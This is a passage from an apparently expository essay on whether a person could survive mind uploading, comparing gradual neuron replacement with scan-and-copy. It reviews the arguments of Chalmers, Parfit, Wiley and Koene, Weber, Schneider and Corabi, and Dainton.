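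Biology supports this comparison up to a point. Fornasiero, Mandad and colleagues (2018), in *Precisely measured protein lifetimes in the mouse brain reveal differences across tissues*, fed mice a labeled amino acid and tracked how quickly it appeared in thousands of brain proteins. Most of the measured proteins in the cortex had half-lives of between 3 and 13 days, though a few lasted for hundreds of days. If human brains are at all similar, most of the protein in Dave's brain today was not there a year ago.

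Cells are different, since most neurons form before birth and the brain never replaces them (Ernst and Frisén 2015, *Adult Neurogenesis in Humans*). The main known exception in humans is the hippocampus, which is important for memory. *Humanised Environmental Enrichment* reviews measurements by Spalding and colleagues, who estimated that about 35 percent of the neurons there belong to a group that renews at 1.75 percent a year. By comparison, Dave's surgeons would replace 12 percent of his entire brain each year.

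So the turnover that everyone survives happens mostly inside cells that stay in place and replace their own molecules with others of the same kinds. This is good evidence that a person does not need their original matter, but weaker evidence against a pessimist who thinks a person needs their original neurons. That pessimist has to explain why a neuron can survive the replacement of its molecules if a brain cannot survive the replacement of its neurons. A biological theorist can answer that a cell rebuilds itself as part of being alive, whereas a surgeon who replaces it with a chip ends its life.

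Chalmers concludes that people could survive gradual uploading insofar as they ordinarily survive over many years. He expects friends and relatives with artificial brains to convince most people of this, though these friends and relatives would report the same thing whether or not they had survived.

### An unbroken stream of consciousness

Chalmers then speeds up the procedure from years to hours, which he thinks makes no difference in principle. A patient can stay conscious for a few hours, and this allows an argument that does not depend on percentages of a brain:

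1. Replacing one neuron or a small group of neurons does not interrupt consciousness, so the patient's consciousness is continuous from each moment to the next.
2. If it is continuous from moment to moment, it is continuous throughout the procedure.
3. If it is continuous throughout, there is a single stream of consciousness from beginning to end.
4. If there is a single stream from beginning to end, the original person survives.

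The comparison to a heap is less of a problem for this argument. A heap gets smaller with every grain removed, so small losses add up. If chips support experience as well as neurons do, the stream of consciousness loses nothing when a chip replaces a neuron, so no losses add up. The last moment of the stream needs no direct link to the first, because each moment only has to flow into the next.

The premises can be disputed. Biological theorists of consciousness reject the first, since they think the patient's experience could fade or stop while he went on talking. The argument is therefore only as strong as the case for conscious chips. Blackmore and Dennett have questioned whether there is a stream of consciousness at all. Olson could reject the fourth premise, because someone who thinks people are organisms can say that a stream might begin in one thing and end in another. Dainton's view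 that survival follows the stream of consciousness would support the fourth premise.

Chalmers calls continuity of consciousness an extremely strong basis for saying that a person continues, especially when other kinds of psychological continuity accompany it. This makes an unbroken stream of consciousness good evidence of survival but not a requirement for it, since people survive dreamless sleep.

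### From hours to an instant

If replacing a brain over hours is safe, doing it over minutes seems safe too, and then over seconds. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, calculate how quickly neurons would have to be replaced. Replacing a whole brain in 100 days would mean replacing 10,000 neurons a second, and doing it in 24 hours would mean replacing a million a second. On the same figures, even Dave's 1 percent a month averages more than 300 neurons a second, and a one-minute procedure would replace about 1.4 billion a second, or a sixtieth of the brain.

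The limit of this series is instant replacement. Chalmers argues from two premises that Dave survives it: Dave survives gradual replacement, and if he survives gradual replacement, he survives instant replacement. Chalmers claims only a presumption in favor of the second premise, because it is hard to see a difference in principle between replacement over a few seconds and instant replacement. The four-step argument is little help here because, as Chalmers concedes, the case for continuous consciousness is less secure when the surgeon replaces large chunks of the brain from one moment to the next. The remaining argument is that no small increase in speed could turn survival into death, which is slippery-slope reasoning again.

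Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate systems carry the person's identity from the old brain to the new one. Even if the replacement takes only a second, there is a moment when the brain is half tissue and half silicon, and the two halves are working together. Instant replacement has no such moment, so the pessimist has a reason to treat it as a special case and does not have to choose an arbitrary speed above which the person would not survive.

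But a surgeon could replace the brain in two steps, with only one hybrid brain in between, and the pessimist needs to say whether the person would survive this. In *The unimportance of identity*, Parfit considers operations that replace 30, 50 or 70 percent of his cells at once with exact duplicates. He finds it hard to believe that replacing some critical set of cells would determine whether he or someone else woke up. Even if there were such a border, nobody could find it by experiment, because whoever woke up would be inclined to believe that he was Parfit.

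Supporters of the reply about intermediate systems can appeal to the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its planks one by one over many years. Most people would say it is still the same ship, and Chalmers thinks they could say so even if the work took days or minutes. A duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new ship. Similarly, a pessimist says that a person survives gradual replacement but not instant replacement.

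Chalmers doubts that the comparison proves much. Whether the repaired ship is "the same ship" seems to be partly a question about words, which its owners could settle by agreeing on a rule. An agreement among Dave's surgeons would not settle whether he will wake up after the operation, which seems to be a deeper question.

Parfit thinks the two questions are more alike than they seem. He imagines that all his brain cells have a defect that will eventually kill him, and that surgeons can replace them with healthy replicas in two ways. They can perform a hundred operations, each of which replaces a hundredth of his brain, or they can remove the entire brain and then insert all the replicas. Parfit accepts that his brain would continue to exist in the first case, like the ship, and that in the second his body would get a new brain. Someone who thinks that a person lasts as long as their brain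 must therefore say that he lives in the first case and dies in the second.

Yet in both cases the surgeons replace the same cells with the same replicas. The only difference is whether they alternate between removing and inserting or do all the removing first. Parfit thinks that this difference cannot matter in itself. His ceasing to exist in the second case would consist in nothing more than this difference, so he concludes that ceasing to exist in this way would not matter either.

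Parfit's critic Mark Johnston replied that a trivial fact can become important because of what it adds up to, so if the order of the operations determines whether someone lives or dies, the order matters. He added that if everything consists in facts about particles, which have no importance in themselves, Parfit's reasoning would imply that nothing is important. Parfit answered that he had in mind a closer relation than the one between particles and people. Someone who knew how every particle in a person's body moved would still have a lot to learn about that person, whereas someone who knows exactly what the surgeons did, and understands the word "person", has nothing left to learn about who woke up.

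This answer works only for people who already accept a deflationary view of survival. Parfit recognizes that most people feel something remains unknown in such cases even after hearing all the details. If they are right, the order of the operations could still determine whether he wakes up.

### Whether replacement and copying stand or fall together

Chalmers takes his argument as far as instant replacement, where the chips go into the patient's own skull. Wiley and Koene add the step from there to scan-and-copy uploading, where the upload might start running in another room. Against anyone who expects to survive gradual replacement but not scan-and-copy, they argue that either both procedures preserve identity or neither does, and they favor the view that both do.

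To make the comparison fair, Wiley and Koene assume that each procedure produces an atom-for-atom identical artificial brain, made of billions of prosthetic neurons with the same connections as the original. In scan-and-copy, technicians freeze the original brain, record its structure and build the artificial brain from that record. In instant replacement, the prosthetics first observe their assigned neurons inside the living brain, as in nanotransfer, and then all take over at once when someone flips a master switch. Wiley and Koene also suppose that the technicians in scan-and-copy freeze the brain at the moment the switch would have been flipped.

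They leave aside procedures that keep the original brain alive, but point out that in-place replacement could also be nondestructive, so the mere possibility of ending up with two people does not distinguish copying from replacement.

One obvious difference between scanning and gradual replacement is distance, but both involve a move. A scanned person would have to turn up across the room, or perhaps on another planet. A prosthetic neuron can't occupy the same place as the neuron it replaces, so the neuron's function also moves, by some 10 to 100 microns measured between the two centers. Over a whole brain, these moves add up to hundreds or even thousands of kilometers.

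If a jump of a few microns preserves identity and a jump of a few meters does not, identity must either fail suddenly at some exact distance or fade as the distance grows. Fading would mean that one artificial brain was 80 percent the original person and 20 percent someone new, while a physically identical brain farther away was mostly someone new. Wiley and Koene find neither option credible and conclude that distance is irrelevant. They also find it suspicious that the supposedly safe distances are those too small for humans to notice, and ask whether much larger or smaller aliens would draw the line somewhere else.

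Adding up the jumps proves little. If each person in a crowd of a million takes a half-meter step to the left, the steps add up to 500 kilometers, but the crowd has moved only half a meter. The rest of the argument is more convincing, because it is hard to believe that someone's survival could depend on whether the new brain started up inside the skull or on a table beside it. But a pessimist can accept this and say that instant replacement is fatal at any distance.

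The rest of the case depends on the argument about speed, which follows the same pattern. As the procedure gets faster, either a tiny increase in speed turns survival into death or the result is more and more a new person. Some people would say that a fast procedure breaks the stream of consciousness. Wiley and Koene ask what theory would make the stream depend on speed when the finished brains are exactly alike. Wiley later returned to this subject in *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity* (2019). Wiley and Koene add that no measurement could ever detect a link between speed and identity. Of two theories with the same physical consequences, they prefer the one without such a link.

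Wiley and Koene deny repeating the mistake about the heap. Everyone agrees that a large mound of sand is a heap and a single grain is not, so the only puzzle is where the change happens. With uploading, people disagree about whether the two ends differ at all.

That is a fair reply, but it works only if there is no independent reason to think that the ends differ, and the identical products do not rule one out. Chalmers' twin example showed that two exactly similar brains can belong to different people. Weber makes the related point that a perfect duplicate of his future self with no causal connection to him would not even be a candidate for being him. What happened before the new brain existed can therefore matter, and the procedures differ in that respect.

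### Immanent causation

Olson once doubted that anyone thought gradual uploading was possible but all-at-once uploading was not. In 2025, Weber defended this position, which he calls selective optimism. He argues that the case for treating all speeds alike assumes that, for any object, how fast its parts change doesn't affect whether it continues to exist. This seems false of ordinary objects. A car can get new parts year after year and remain the same car. But if mechanics threw away all its parts overnight and assembled the same model from new ones, the owner would have a different car. Similarly, if all of a tree's cells were replaced in an instant, there would be a new tree.

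Weber accepts that this needs an explanation, because slow and fast replacement can look like the same process at different speeds. His explanation is immanent causation, in which an object's earlier states cause its later ones. A ball, for example, is red and round today because it was red and round yesterday. The opposite is transeunt causation, in which one object affects another. Weber imagines that one of Michelangelo's statues has crumbled and that someone gathers all the original matter and arranges it exactly as before. He says the result is a replica, because too little immanent causation connects it to the old statue.

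The level of immanent causation depends on how far an object's old parts, rather than newly arrived ones, cause its next state. After a while the object incorporates new parts, and they then count as old. An object can therefore lose every original part and still keep a high level of immanent causation throughout.

Weber illustrates this with an object made of 100 identical parts that contribute equally to its next state. A new part becomes an old one after three units of time. If one part is replaced per unit, ten have been replaced by time 10, but the first seven replacements have become old parts. That leaves 3 new parts and 97 old ones, so the level of immanent causation is 0.97. If five parts are replaced per unit, 15 are new at time 10 and the level is 0.85. At ten parts per unit, 30 are new and the level is 0.70.

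If r parts are replaced per unit of time, the level settles at 1 − 3r/100 while the replacement goes on. At 20 parts per unit, the level would be 0.40. At 34 per unit, all the object's parts would be new by time 3, and the level would be zero. Instant replacement brings the level to zero in one step.

Weber applies this to the brain. If surgeons spread the replacement over several weeks, the silicon neurons have time to become old parts, and a single object turns from an organic brain into a silicon one. In instant replacement, the next state comes entirely from prosthetics that have not yet played an active part in the brain's functioning, so one brain ceases to exist and another takes over. The same happens in scan-and-copy.

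Weber moves from claims about brains to claims about people by relying on the narrow psychological view, which requires mental continuity to have its normal cause, a continuing brain. His formal argument treats this continuity as necessary for survival, but meeting that condition does not guarantee that anyone survives. This gap in the argument is easy to fill, because the views he relies on also hold that people survive as long as their brain exists and supports their mental life.

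He points out that gradual replacement may also allow survival on the standard biological view, which holds that the brain is not essential to an organism. The organism could live on with silicon in its head, whereas we can assume that scan-and-copy destroys it. This kind of survival would be limited for someone who wanted to leave biology behind. Because the survivor would be the animal, the person would die if its body later died, even if the chips went on working elsewhere. Goldwater does not count gradual replacement as uploading at all. Weber calls that a verbal issue, but the objection has some force on this view of survival, because the person never leaves the organism.

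### When a chip becomes part of a brain

Weber says little about what incorporation involves. On his account, silicon neurons become old parts as they play an active role in the brain's functioning. He doesn't estimate how long this takes, and the three units in his model are only an assumption. The results depend heavily on the incorporation time. If a chip needed 30 days to become part of a brain, an even replacement over 100 days would have a level of 0.70. If it needed one second, a replacement that took a minute would have a level of about 0.98. Nobody can use the model to tell whether an hour-long procedure is safe without knowing the incorporation time.

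A chip starts to take part in the brain's functioning as soon as it passes on its first signal. If taking part is enough, replacement at almost any speed short of instantaneous would preserve the brain. Weber's position would then be close to the reply about intermediate systems, and immanent causation would explain why those systems matter.

The master switch is a harder test. In Wiley and Koene's case, the prosthetic neurons observe the brain from inside it before they take over. Weber can say that observing is not enough, because the prosthetics have not yet affected anything. But suppose that, before anyone flips the switch, each prosthetic does its neuron's job for one second and the neuron then resumes. Every prosthetic has now taken an active part in the brain's functioning. If that makes them old parts, the level of immanent causation stays high when the switch flips, and the person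 survives an instant replacement. If it does not, Weber needs to say what else incorporation requires.

He also requires that enough old parts remain at each step to integrate the new ones. This requirement rules out the master switch only if the prosthetics still count as new, which is the point in question.

The appeal to immanent causation also risks circularity. Immanent causation by definition takes place within one object, so to know whether a causal link is immanent, we must already know whether one object or two are involved. When the switch flips, the neurons' earlier activity helps determine what the prosthetics do next, since otherwise the new brain could not continue the same thought. Weber has to count this as one brain affecting another. Whether he is right depends on what belongs to the original brain, and incorporation was supposed to determine that.

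These problems affect his explanation more than his examples. Gardeners know that a graft can become part of a tree, even if they can't say exactly when. The example of replacing a car's parts overnight still gives us good reason to suspect that the speed of replacement can affect whether an object persists.

The toy model again raises the problem of vagueness, because the level of immanent causation falls in a straight line as replacement speeds up, with no natural break at which the object should cease to exist. Weber accepts that he must choose between a sharp cutoff and a range of borderline cases, but he thinks everyone already faces this choice about trees and cars. He suggests that identity may be fully preserved above some threshold, with borderline cases only below it, and that the threshold itself has no exact location. A level of 0.97 would then not mean that 3 percent of the person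 had died. He also uses the appeal to simplicity against people who think that speed matters to other objects but not to us, since they need to explain why we are an exception.

Most people find it much harder to accept borderline survival for themselves than for a car. According to Weber, this is because we imagine our own future from the inside. To imagine borderline survival that way, we would have to imagine a borderline case of experience, which we cannot do. He argues that such survival may still be possible.

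Parfit also accepts borderline cases, but he concludes from them that the question of who wakes up is empty and that identity is not what matters. Weber can resist that conclusion, since a man may have good reason to prefer a full head of hair even though there is no exact number of hairs at which he becomes bald. But Weber also needs a reason why Dave should care whether his chips had time to become old parts, when his memories, character and experience would be the same either way. Weber cannot get that reason from the comparison with cars and trees, because whether a car is still the same car may be partly a matter of how people choose to talk, as Chalmers said of the ship, whereas Dave wants to know whether he will wake up.

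## Corabi and Schneider's objections to surviving any upload

Schneider and Corabi doubt that anyone could survive either a sudden or a gradual replacement of their brain, whereas Weber thinks a person could survive only the gradual kind. They made their case in their paper for the 2012 symposium and returned to it in a 2014 chapter, *If You Upload, Will You Survive?*, after Chalmers had replied. Their main objection to copying a brain into a computer is that the person would have to vanish from one place and appear in another without crossing the space between. They think gradual uploading involves the same kind of jump, and they add that if it preserved someone's consciousness, it could preserve it in two places at once.

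### Objects, people and continuations

Schneider and Corabi begin with two old disputes about objects in general. The first is whether an object is anything more than its properties. An apple is red, round and sweet. On the substratum view, something underneath has these properties and is not itself a property. On the bundle view, the apple is just the collection of these properties. The second dispute is about how objects last. Three-dimensionalists think the whole apple is present at every moment of its existence. Four-dimensionalists think the apple extends through time as a road extends through space, so only part of it is present at any one moment. Lewis's view of people as series of stages is four-dimensionalist.

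On any of these views, an uploaded person seems to jump from one place to another. Whether Dave has a substratum or is a bundle of properties, the substratum or bundle has to leave his brain and arrive in the computer. A three-dimensionalist must say that the whole of Dave is in the laboratory at one moment and in the computer room at the next, and a four-dimensionalist must say that his life comes in two pieces with a gap between them. Chalmers suspects that the disputes between these views have no determinate answers, and he notes that Schneider and Corabi say their central arguments do not depend on these disputes.

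But a four-dimensionalist may find the gap easier to accept. Four-dimensionalists think a life is a series of parts, united by some relation. If that relation is psychological, as Lewis thought, the parts don't have to be next to one another in space. Someone who agrees with Lewis would want a further reason to believe that a life can't have a gap.

Robert Clowes and Klaus Gärtner summarize both papers in *The Mind-Technology Problem*, a 2021 collection they edited with Hipólito. Clowes and Gärtner say Schneider and Corabi consider several theories of what a person is, including that a person is a soul, a material thing or a being with psychological continuity, and find uploading about equally unpromising under each.

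Schneider and Corabi also ask whether an upload could be a "continuation" of someone without being numerically identical to them. They imagine an embryo called Ally that splits into twins. Neither twin is Ally, yet people would not normally say that Ally had died. A person who could not survive uploading might settle for a continuation, as Parfit would. But Schneider and Corabi point out that the twins' bodies grow out of Ally's body, and that when surgeons transplant half a brain, the tissue itself goes into the new head. A computer running a copy of a brain has no such physical link to the original, so they conclude that the upload is not even a continuation. Clowes and Gärtner report that, on Schneider and Corabi's view, anyone who chooses to upload is committing suicide.

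Clowes and Gärtner object that it is unclear how the embryo example applies to psychological properties. Ally has no memories or plans for the twins to inherit, so the example could involve only physical continuity. It therefore cannot show which kind of continuity matters when a person's memories and body are separated.

### Fernando's journey from Siena to Washington

In their chapter of the 2021 collection, Schneider and Corabi illustrate the jump with a man called Fernando. A machine in Siena scans his brain and destroys it, and a computer in Washington, D.C., runs the reconstruction. If Fernando survives, he stops existing in Siena and starts existing again in Washington almost at once. The signal between the two cities carries only an abstract description of how his neurons were connected, which Schneider and Corabi do not regard as Fernando. He could not reappear until a computer had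 used the description to build a copy.

The speed of the trip is odd, but Corabi and Schneider put more weight on the missing route. As far as anyone knows, no natural object of ordinary size gets from one place to another without passing through the places between. The distance between Siena and Washington makes the example vivid, but the argument would be the same if the computer stood beside the operating table. They trust this rule about objects more than any intuition about when a person continues to exist.

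This is a reasonable preference, since intuitions about people vary widely between thought experiments. But the rule needs some care. Suppose a watchmaker in Siena takes a watch apart and posts the pieces to Washington in separate parcels, where a colleague reassembles them. While the parcels are in the air there is arguably no watch anywhere, yet most owners would accept that they had got their own watch back. If the watchmaker instead posted drawings and the colleague built a watch from them, the owner would have a copy. The difference is that the watch's parts were sent in the first case and only a description in the second. So the case against Fernando's survival seems to be that nothing he was made of went to Washington, which is Olson's point about sending a shoe by telegraph. Weber's account of immanent causation is one attempt to explain why that should matter.

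Schneider also uses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, which she discusses with Pete Mandik. The hero, Jake Sullivan, has himself scanned in the hope of escaping a brain tumor. The scan does no damage, and he is astonished to wake up on the operating table still in his old body. Schneider and Mandik think he should have been suspicious beforehand. His brain would stay where it was, so his consciousness would somehow have to get into a computer without it, and later into an android made of completely different material. The upload could also go into several androids, and at most one of them could be Jake.

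The story is persuasive mainly because Jake is still lying there. This is the argument from the harmless scan, which would be just as strong if objects often jumped from place to place. Fernando's case is a better test of the discontinuity argument, because the machine in Siena leaves nobody behind, but it is also less clear. Someone inclined to think that a teletransporter's passenger survives will probably think Fernando does too, and will take his case as a counterexample to the rule about objects.

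### Whether universities and databases jump

Chalmers replies that some objects do move in this way. One is Yale University, which moved from Wethersfield to New Haven in the early eighteenth century. He does not know exactly how, but supposes that somebody issued a decree and the university changed towns at that moment, without passing through the countryside between them. It might also have existed for a while in both towns or in neither. Another example is a database, which an engineer can move by transferring it to a distant machine and erasing it from the first one. Chalmers concludes that a plausible theory of objects has to allow for such cases, whether it treats objects as substrata or as bundles.

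He anticipates the answer that people are more fundamental than universities. He says Schneider and Corabi can't easily give it because they want their arguments to work for materialists, who think people are also made of more basic things. A dualist could say that people are fundamental, but then people would be nonphysical, and there is little reason to expect nonphysical things to obey the same rules about movement as physical ones.

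Schneider and Corabi reply that a university is a conventional object, while a human being is a natural one. Whether Yale continues to exist depends on charters, trustees and what people agree to count as Yale, so its history can be as strange as those people allow, but a decree could not move a human being to New Haven. Their 2021 chapter gives this reply briefly and refers readers to the 2014 chapter for details.

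This is a good answer to the Yale example, and Chalmers would struggle to reject it, since he draws much the same contrast between Dave and the ship of Theseus. The example refutes the claim that no object of any kind can jump, but not the narrower claim that no natural object can.

A database is harder to dismiss, because moving one takes more than a decree. Goldwater offers a way to deal with it. As a child, he could not understand how his father's fax machine sent a sheet of paper down a telephone line, or why the sheet was still there afterwards. In fact, the paper stayed where it was, and the machine sent instructions that another machine used to mark a different sheet. Goldwater argues that uploading a file works in the same way, which is why a video stays on the phone after its owner posts it online. If he is right, the engineer copies the database and then deletes the original. People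 say that the database has moved because they care about the information, and any copy of the information will do.

A database is a good precedent for Fernando only if he is also a kind of information. Schneider and Corabi deny this because they hold that people are concrete particulars, like chairs and coffee cups. Schneider also rejects the idea that a mind is a program.

But once they limit the rule to natural objects, they also need the premise that a person is a natural object. They write as though this were equally clear for a "human being" and a "human person". Someone who holds a psychological theory of personal identity will agree that the human being, the animal that eats and breathes, is a natural object, but may deny that the person is, because on that theory a person lasts as long as the right memories and intentions do. The discontinuity argument gives no independent reason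 to reject that theory. It is a problem, though, for anyone who believes both that people are material things and that Fernando wakes up in Washington.

Schneider and Corabi separately reply to the psychological theorist that an upload might not fully preserve psychological continuity. Suppose Fernando remembers his daughter's birthday party. They suggest that his present state may be a memory of the party only if the party caused it in a suitably intimate way. A computer state that reproduces what the party looked like may not qualify if it is causally connected to the party only through a scanner and a transmission. This requirement amounts to the narrow version of the psychological theory. On Parfit's wide version, causation through a good scanner would be sufficient.

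### The "dramatic moment" in gradual uploading

Schneider and Corabi think their objections also apply to Dave, whose surgeons replace 1 percent of his brain each month, even though the replacement is gradual. Chalmers quotes them as saying that gradual uploading still includes a "dramatic moment at which the data is assembled by the computer host", when the functional isomorph comes into being.

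Taken at face value, this describes scan-and-copy uploading with a slow scanner. Technicians remove a little of the brain at a time and send a record of each piece to a computer, which stores the records until it has them all, then puts them together and starts the program. The removal may take years, but the person in the computer begins all at once and in a different place from the brain, so if Fernando's trip would kill him, this procedure would too.

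Chalmers says that this procedure is not what he means by gradual uploading. In his version, each replacement part starts working as soon as the original part is removed, so there is a complete working isomorph of the original brain at every stage and never a finished but inactive copy. If the person moves at all, he moves one neuron at a time. Chalmers had already distinguished the two procedures in his original article.

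Clowes and Gärtner instead take the dramatic moment to be when the computer processes the information about a replaced part to bring that part into existence, which would mean a small jump for each part rather than a large one at the end. This gives Schneider and Corabi a more relevant objection, because in nanotransfer the work of each neuron may pass by radio to a computer outside the skull. If the computer is in Washington and Dave is in Siena, something that used to happen in Siena now happens in Washington, although only a signal crossed the Atlantic.

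Even so, it is hard to find anything that jumps. When a mechanic replaces a car's dead battery with one from a warehouse, the car loses one part and gains another, but no battery jumps between the car and the warehouse. Dave likewise loses a neuron and gains a circuit, though the circuit is far from the rest of him. The remaining difficulty is whether one person could be spread over two cities, with the two halves of his brain in constant radio contact.

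In 2021 Schneider and Corabi allowed that a cognitive system might be scattered in space and still be highly integrated. But they doubt that an ordinary biological person could become such a system and survive, because survival may require a "wormlike" path through space and time, in which the person's successive locations form one unbroken tube. Dave's path would not be wormlike, because a second region would appear in Washington, grow for eight years and end up as all that was left of him.

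If the surgeons put the chips inside his head, however, he follows a continuous path through space and time, as anyone does. The discontinuity argument then does not apply to gradual uploading, and Schneider and Corabi have to rely on the change of material. They say that a switch from neurons to silicon might, for all anyone knows, end one person and begin another, and they find this more plausible the faster and more radical the change is. But they add that nobody can be certain that the person has ceased to exist, which is a much weaker claim than calling the procedure suicide. They also do not answer Chalmers' question about which month, or which neuron, would be fatal.

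### Minds that already extend beyond the head

Clowes and Gärtner propose another way around the jump, which they call slow continuous uploading. It relies on the extended mind thesis, which Chalmers and the philosopher Andy Clark put forward in 1998. Their best-known example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he needs to know in a notebook and consults it as readily as other people consult their memories. Clark and Chalmers say that when he looks up the way to a museum, the notebook serves as part of his mind.

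Clowes and Gärtner give Otto a smartphone instead. Whatever part of his mind is in his apps is already digital and needs no scanning. Over time, he may hand over more of his autobiographical memory and planning to such devices, along with much of his self-control, as people do when they let a fitness tracker prompt them to walk. If much of a person comes to exist online in this way, they suggest, losing the biological part might be a less violent break than Fernando's.

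Schneider and Corabi answer that the devices have too little to do with consciousness. A heart-rate app takes in one measurement and shows one number, whereas the regions of a brain exchange signals over a vast number of connections. They also insist that even if a mind extended into a device, the person would not necessarily survive the destruction of the brain. On present technology they are surely right, since Otto would be dead if his brain stopped working, even if his phone and online accounts carried on.

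In making this reply, though, they concede that if the brain processes that directly give rise to consciousness were already spread across outside devices, there might be no dramatic difference between the person before the upload and the person after it. They think this is far off and may be impossible, because nobody knows whether anything but a brain can support consciousness. But Dave would be in this condition halfway through a nanotransfer by radio, provided that the circuits support experience as well as neurons do. Chalmers assumes that they do when he argues about survival. So the objection from scattered parts seems to depend on the earlier dispute about whether chips can support consciousness, and to lose most of its force if Chalmers is right that they can.

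### Uploading one person to two places

The other objection to gradual uploading does not depend on jumps. Chalmers had argued that an unbroken stream of consciousness from the first replacement to the last would ensure that Dave survived. Schneider and Corabi imagine someone whom technicians gradually upload to two locations. Chalmers quotes their opening premise, and the argument needs something like the other two steps to reach a conclusion about survival:

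1. If gradual uploading preserves the continuity of consciousness, that continuity can be duplicated in multiple locations.
2. A person cannot be duplicated in multiple locations, because two people in different places are not numerically identical.
3. So if gradual uploading preserves the continuity of consciousness, that continuity is not enough to make someone the same person.

Chalmers thinks the first premise is much less obvious than it looks. In gradual uploading, the new parts have to work together with what remains of the brain from the start, so duplication is harder to imagine than sending a file to two computers. Suppose Dave's surgeons build two circuits for every neuron they remove, one in Siena and one in Washington, and both circuits receive the signals the neuron would have received.

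The surgeons might let only the Siena circuits send signals back to the brain. The Washington circuits would then be a backup that tracks the activity of Dave's brain without affecting it. Chalmers says such a copy is not causally integrated with the brain, so Dave's stream of consciousness does not run through it. If someone later disconnected the backup and ran it by itself, it would be a copy of Dave that had never been part of him.

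Both sets of circuits might instead drive the brain, though either set would be enough by itself. Philosophers call this causal overdetermination. Chalmers thinks it most natural to regard the brain and both sets of circuits as a single system, so there would still be only one Dave.

To get two people, the engineers would have to separate the sets by cutting the connection between Siena and Washington once the last neuron was gone. That would leave two complete systems, each with some claim to have continued Dave's stream of consciousness. Chalmers accepts that such a case may be possible. He calls it fission and compares it to slowly splitting someone's brain while they are awake. Perhaps Dave would survive in a way that falls short of identity but keeps much of what people care about in it. Philosophers already have to account for divided brains, and Chalmers doesn't think uploading makes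 the problem any harder.

His replies make the first premise look harder to satisfy, but they do not refute it, because the last version of the story is enough to make it true. If the argument works, it shows that continuity of consciousness does not guarantee identity in every possible case. The last premise of Chalmers' argument from an unbroken stream should therefore have an exception for streams that divide. But the argument does not show that Dave dies when his surgeons build only one set of circuits and his stream never divides.

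To reach that conclusion, Schneider and Corabi would need the principle that nothing that can be duplicated can secure a person's survival. Their own embryo example counts against this principle. Ally's physical continuity was duplicated when she became twins, but most embryos never split, and nobody doubts that an embryo that stays whole is the same embryo a day later, even though it might have split. If physical continuity can secure survival when it does not branch, it is hard to see why continuity of consciousness could not.

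The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, who also contributed to the volume edited by Clowes and colleagues, uses duplication more selectively. He relies on a principle he calls Survival Solitude, which allows a person only one survivor. He thinks a computer simulation of a brain fails this test, even if engineers run only one, because they could run any number and need not destroy the original. Gradual replacement passes because at each step there is only one candidate, the existing brain with a prosthesis in place of the part the surgeon removed. Piccinini thinks a person might in principle survive such a replacement, but he does not expect anyone to carry it out. It would take too long and probably do intolerable damage, and nobody knows how to build prostheses that exactly match the circuits they replace.

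The story of Siena and Washington is also awkward for Piccinini. He sets aside brain division as a counterexample partly because each half would carry on with only part of the original mind, but Dave's two sets of circuits would each be complete. Piccinini could answer that Dave does not survive when the engineers cut the connection. But then his survival would depend on whether they had built a second set, and this kind of dependence on a rival makes closest-continuer theories hard to believe.

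## Dainton's view that survival follows the stream of consciousness

Barry Dainton, like Weber, thinks that a person could survive gradual uploading but not scan-and-copy. Weber's reason is that a brain can outlast the slow replacement of its parts, while Dainton's is that a stream of consciousness can continue through gradual replacement but not from a brain to a copy of it. Dainton developed the theory in *The Phenomenal Self* (2008) and discussed uploading in his contribution to the symposium, *On singularities and simulations* (2012).

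### Why the stream matters more than memory

Phenomenal continuity is the flow of one moment of experience into the next. When someone hears a long note on a violin, each brief phase of the note runs into the next, and the listener experiences the two together rather than as separate sounds. Dainton calls experiences united in this way "co-conscious". Experiences can happen at the same time without being co-conscious. If one passenger on a train has a headache while another looks at a field, nobody has both experiences. An entire morning is too long to experience all at once, but its moments form a chain in which each is co-conscious with the next, and this chain is a stream of consciousness.

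John Locke tied personal identity to consciousness in the seventeenth century. Most of his modern followers take this to mean memories, beliefs, intentions and character. Dainton thinks the stream of consciousness is a better guide, because we can easily imagine surviving enormous changes of memory and character as long as experience continues. Prospect's *Is there such a thing as the self?* (2014), a review of one of his later books, gives the example of a scientist who replaces your psychology with a duplicate of the comedian Steve Coogan's while you lie in a warm bath. Suppose the feeling of warmth never stops. At the end, somebody in the bath feels warm and believes he is Coogan. If boiling water were about to pour in, you would have reason to dread it.

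Memory and character could also continue without the stream. Dainton and Bayne, in *Consciousness as a guide to personal persistence*, apply the distinction to an old puzzle from the philosopher Bernard Williams. If a machine exchanges two people's memories and characters, the two seem to have swapped bodies. But suppose someone tells you that he will torture you tomorrow, after wiping your mind and filling it with another person's memories. This sounds like torture preceded by madness, although it describes half of the same exchange. The puzzle arises because neither description specifies what happens to the streams. A natural explanation is that we picture them moving with the memories in the first case and staying with the bodies in the second.

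The way people think about dementia gives the view some support. A person with severe dementia may lose nearly all their memories and plans, and their character may change beyond recognition. Yet people who fear the disease usually fear what it will be like for them, and want good care for their own sake. A theory that requires memory or character to last has trouble explaining this. Dainton's view can explain it because the patient's ability to have experiences may be intact.

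### Sleep and the capacity for experience

Streams of consciousness stop during dreamless sleep. Dave, whose surgeons replace 1 percent of his brain each month, goes to sleep about 3,000 times before they finish. If people survived only as long as they were having experiences, no one would survive a dreamless sleep, and Dave would not last until his second operation. The philosopher Galen Strawson accepts that selves are this short-lived, but Dainton does not.

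Dainton's solution is that a subject of experience is something with the capacity to have experiences, which a sleeper keeps but does not use. Your capacities for sight and hearing both belong to you because, if both were active, you would see and hear as part of one experience. Similarly, the capacities you had before falling asleep and those you have on waking belong to the same subject if the systems in between would have produced a single stream of experience had they been conscious throughout. Chalmers calls this relation C-continuity. In *From Phenomenal Selves to Hyperselves* (2015), Dainton defends the stronger claim that we are nothing more than capacities for consciousness.

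Dainton compares the persistence of a subject to the third rail that powers some electric trains. The electrical potential between two stations is continuous whether the rail is one long piece of metal or several short pieces laid end to end. He thinks a potential for continuous experience can likewise last while new neurons replace old ones, even very rapidly. Some philosophers would say that new neurons bring new capacities, because they hold that a capacity is identical to its physical basis. Dainton replies that the subject survives even then, provided the potential is never interrupted.

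### The verdicts on uploading

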